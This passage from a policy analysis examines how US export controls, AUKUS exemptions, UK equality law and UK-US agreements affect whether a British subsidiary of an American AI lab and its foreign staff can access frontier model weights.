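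In 2011 the State Department introduced an alternative that let companies share ITAR technology with such employees if the employees held a security clearance from their own government, or if the company screened them for close ties to certain countries. The British government published a technology security plan for companies to use. *US International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)* contains answers to companies' questions that the British government agreed with the State Department.

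Babcock seems to have used clearance in this way on other contracts. The tribunal in Narli's case found that people of any nationality normally needed Security Check clearance for unescorted access to Babcock's production building in Bristol, partly because of ITAR work there. An individual check can still disadvantage some nationalities, for example if it requires years of residence in Britain, but an employer may be able to justify such indirect discrimination.

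A commercial AI lab can't copy the whole system, because it can't order government vetting for staff who work only on its own models. It can do its own screening, which the EAR also accept for some employees. The government has more freedom as an employer than LondonCo does. In *Mr F G Chirila v The Ministry of Defence*, the ministry relied on an exception that lets the Crown restrict jobs by nationality.

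Australia has a more formal solution. In the Australian Capital Territory, the defence company BAE Systems got an exemption from local discrimination law for its ITAR work. The conditions published by the ACT Government require BAE to take all reasonable steps to avoid discriminating, including asking the US State Department to approve the nationality of any employee or applicant the contract would exclude. The Equality Act has no similar procedure for individual British employers.

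### Agreements that already reduce conflict

AUKUS, the security partnership between Australia, the UK and the US, has led to the biggest recent changes in export rules. In April 2024 BIS removed most of the remaining list-based licence requirements for sending items under the EAR to the UK and Australia. An ITAR exemption followed in September 2024. It lets approved users in the three countries transfer much military technology without a licence, though technologies on an excluded list still need one.

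These exemptions make little difference to a commercial model, because its weights are probably EAR99 and the parent can therefore already send them to London without a licence. The ITAR exemption could help if LondonCo retrained a model for a weapons programme and the weights became controlled military technology. LondonCo would have to be an approved user, and the technology couldn't be on the excluded list. Neither exemption entitles the Chinese researcher to access technology just because it may lawfully enter Britain. Nor does either stop the Commerce Department from sending an is-informed letter, as it did to Anthropic in June.

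The UK and the US have had a general agreement on classified information since 1961. Under it, each government protects the other's secrets to an equivalent standard and does not pass them to a third country without permission. The agreement also helps each government recognise the other's security clearances. It could cover model weights if a government had classified them, for instance because they contained secret training data. But the US government can normally classify only information that it owns, controls or has had produced for it, so it could not normally classify an ordinary commercial model.

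The Technology Prosperity Deal, which President Trump and Keir Starmer signed during Trump's state visit in September 2025, comes closest to the subject. It covers AI, quantum technology and civil nuclear power. On AI, the two governments promise cooperation between AISI and its American counterpart, including on standards and on understanding the most advanced models. The deal is not legally binding, and it doesn't set rules for guarding model weights or guarantee that London staff can use them.

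The United States suspended work on the deal in December 2025 over wider trade disagreements, reportedly including Britain's digital services tax and food standards. It is unclear whether work has fully resumed. Because a dispute unrelated to AI security halted the work, the deal is a poor basis for a lab's staffing plans.

### Would an exemption or a joint standard last?

Britain's June 2026 request for an exemption failed, but BIS could write a permanent exemption for allies into any future control, like the one in the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule. It could also exempt the foreign employees of American labs, as the Commerce Department did for Mythos 5.

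Under a joint standard, the two governments could set conditions for how a lab must protect its weights, including from employees recruited by a foreign state, and allow approved offices in either country to work on the same models. Individual screening could replace broad nationality bans, which would reduce the legal risk under the Equality Act. The conditions would also give American officials a better justification for exempting Britain.

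The main objection is that Washington could suspend either arrangement at any time. Under the EAR, BIS can revise, suspend or revoke any licence exception without notice. A joint standard in a memorandum would be no more secure, and companies could still agree privately to keep a model from British officials. American officials would have the strongest reasons to withdraw access in a crisis, when Britain would need it most.

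A statute or treaty could make suspension harder. Congress provided for the AUKUS exemption from ITAR in a statute, which a president can't repeal alone. The two countries have also had a defence trade treaty in force since 2012, although companies have used it little. But Congress is unlikely to give up emergency powers over frontier models, and a treaty would probably contain a national security exception. A more realistic protection would be to ensure that suspension would harm the United States as well. AISI has more testing capacity than its American counterpart, for example, and London researchers help build and repair the models. If American officials depended on that work, they would have a reason to keep the exemption.

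An exemption could still be worth having even if the US can suspend it. Labs need to know day to day whether a new British employee may open a file, and a written exemption would settle that. The US government would also have to announce any change, whereas the UK now has to ask for special treatment after it has lost access. But the UK government shouldn't rely on an exemption as protection against another order like the one in June.

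Keeping more weights in British data centres would give the UK some protection that didn't depend on American goodwill. Ministers could then use the 1980 Act to forbid LondonCo to obey a US order to shut down its copy. But the parent would first have to agree to put a usable copy there. If it kept the decryption keys in California, LondonCo couldn't open its copy.
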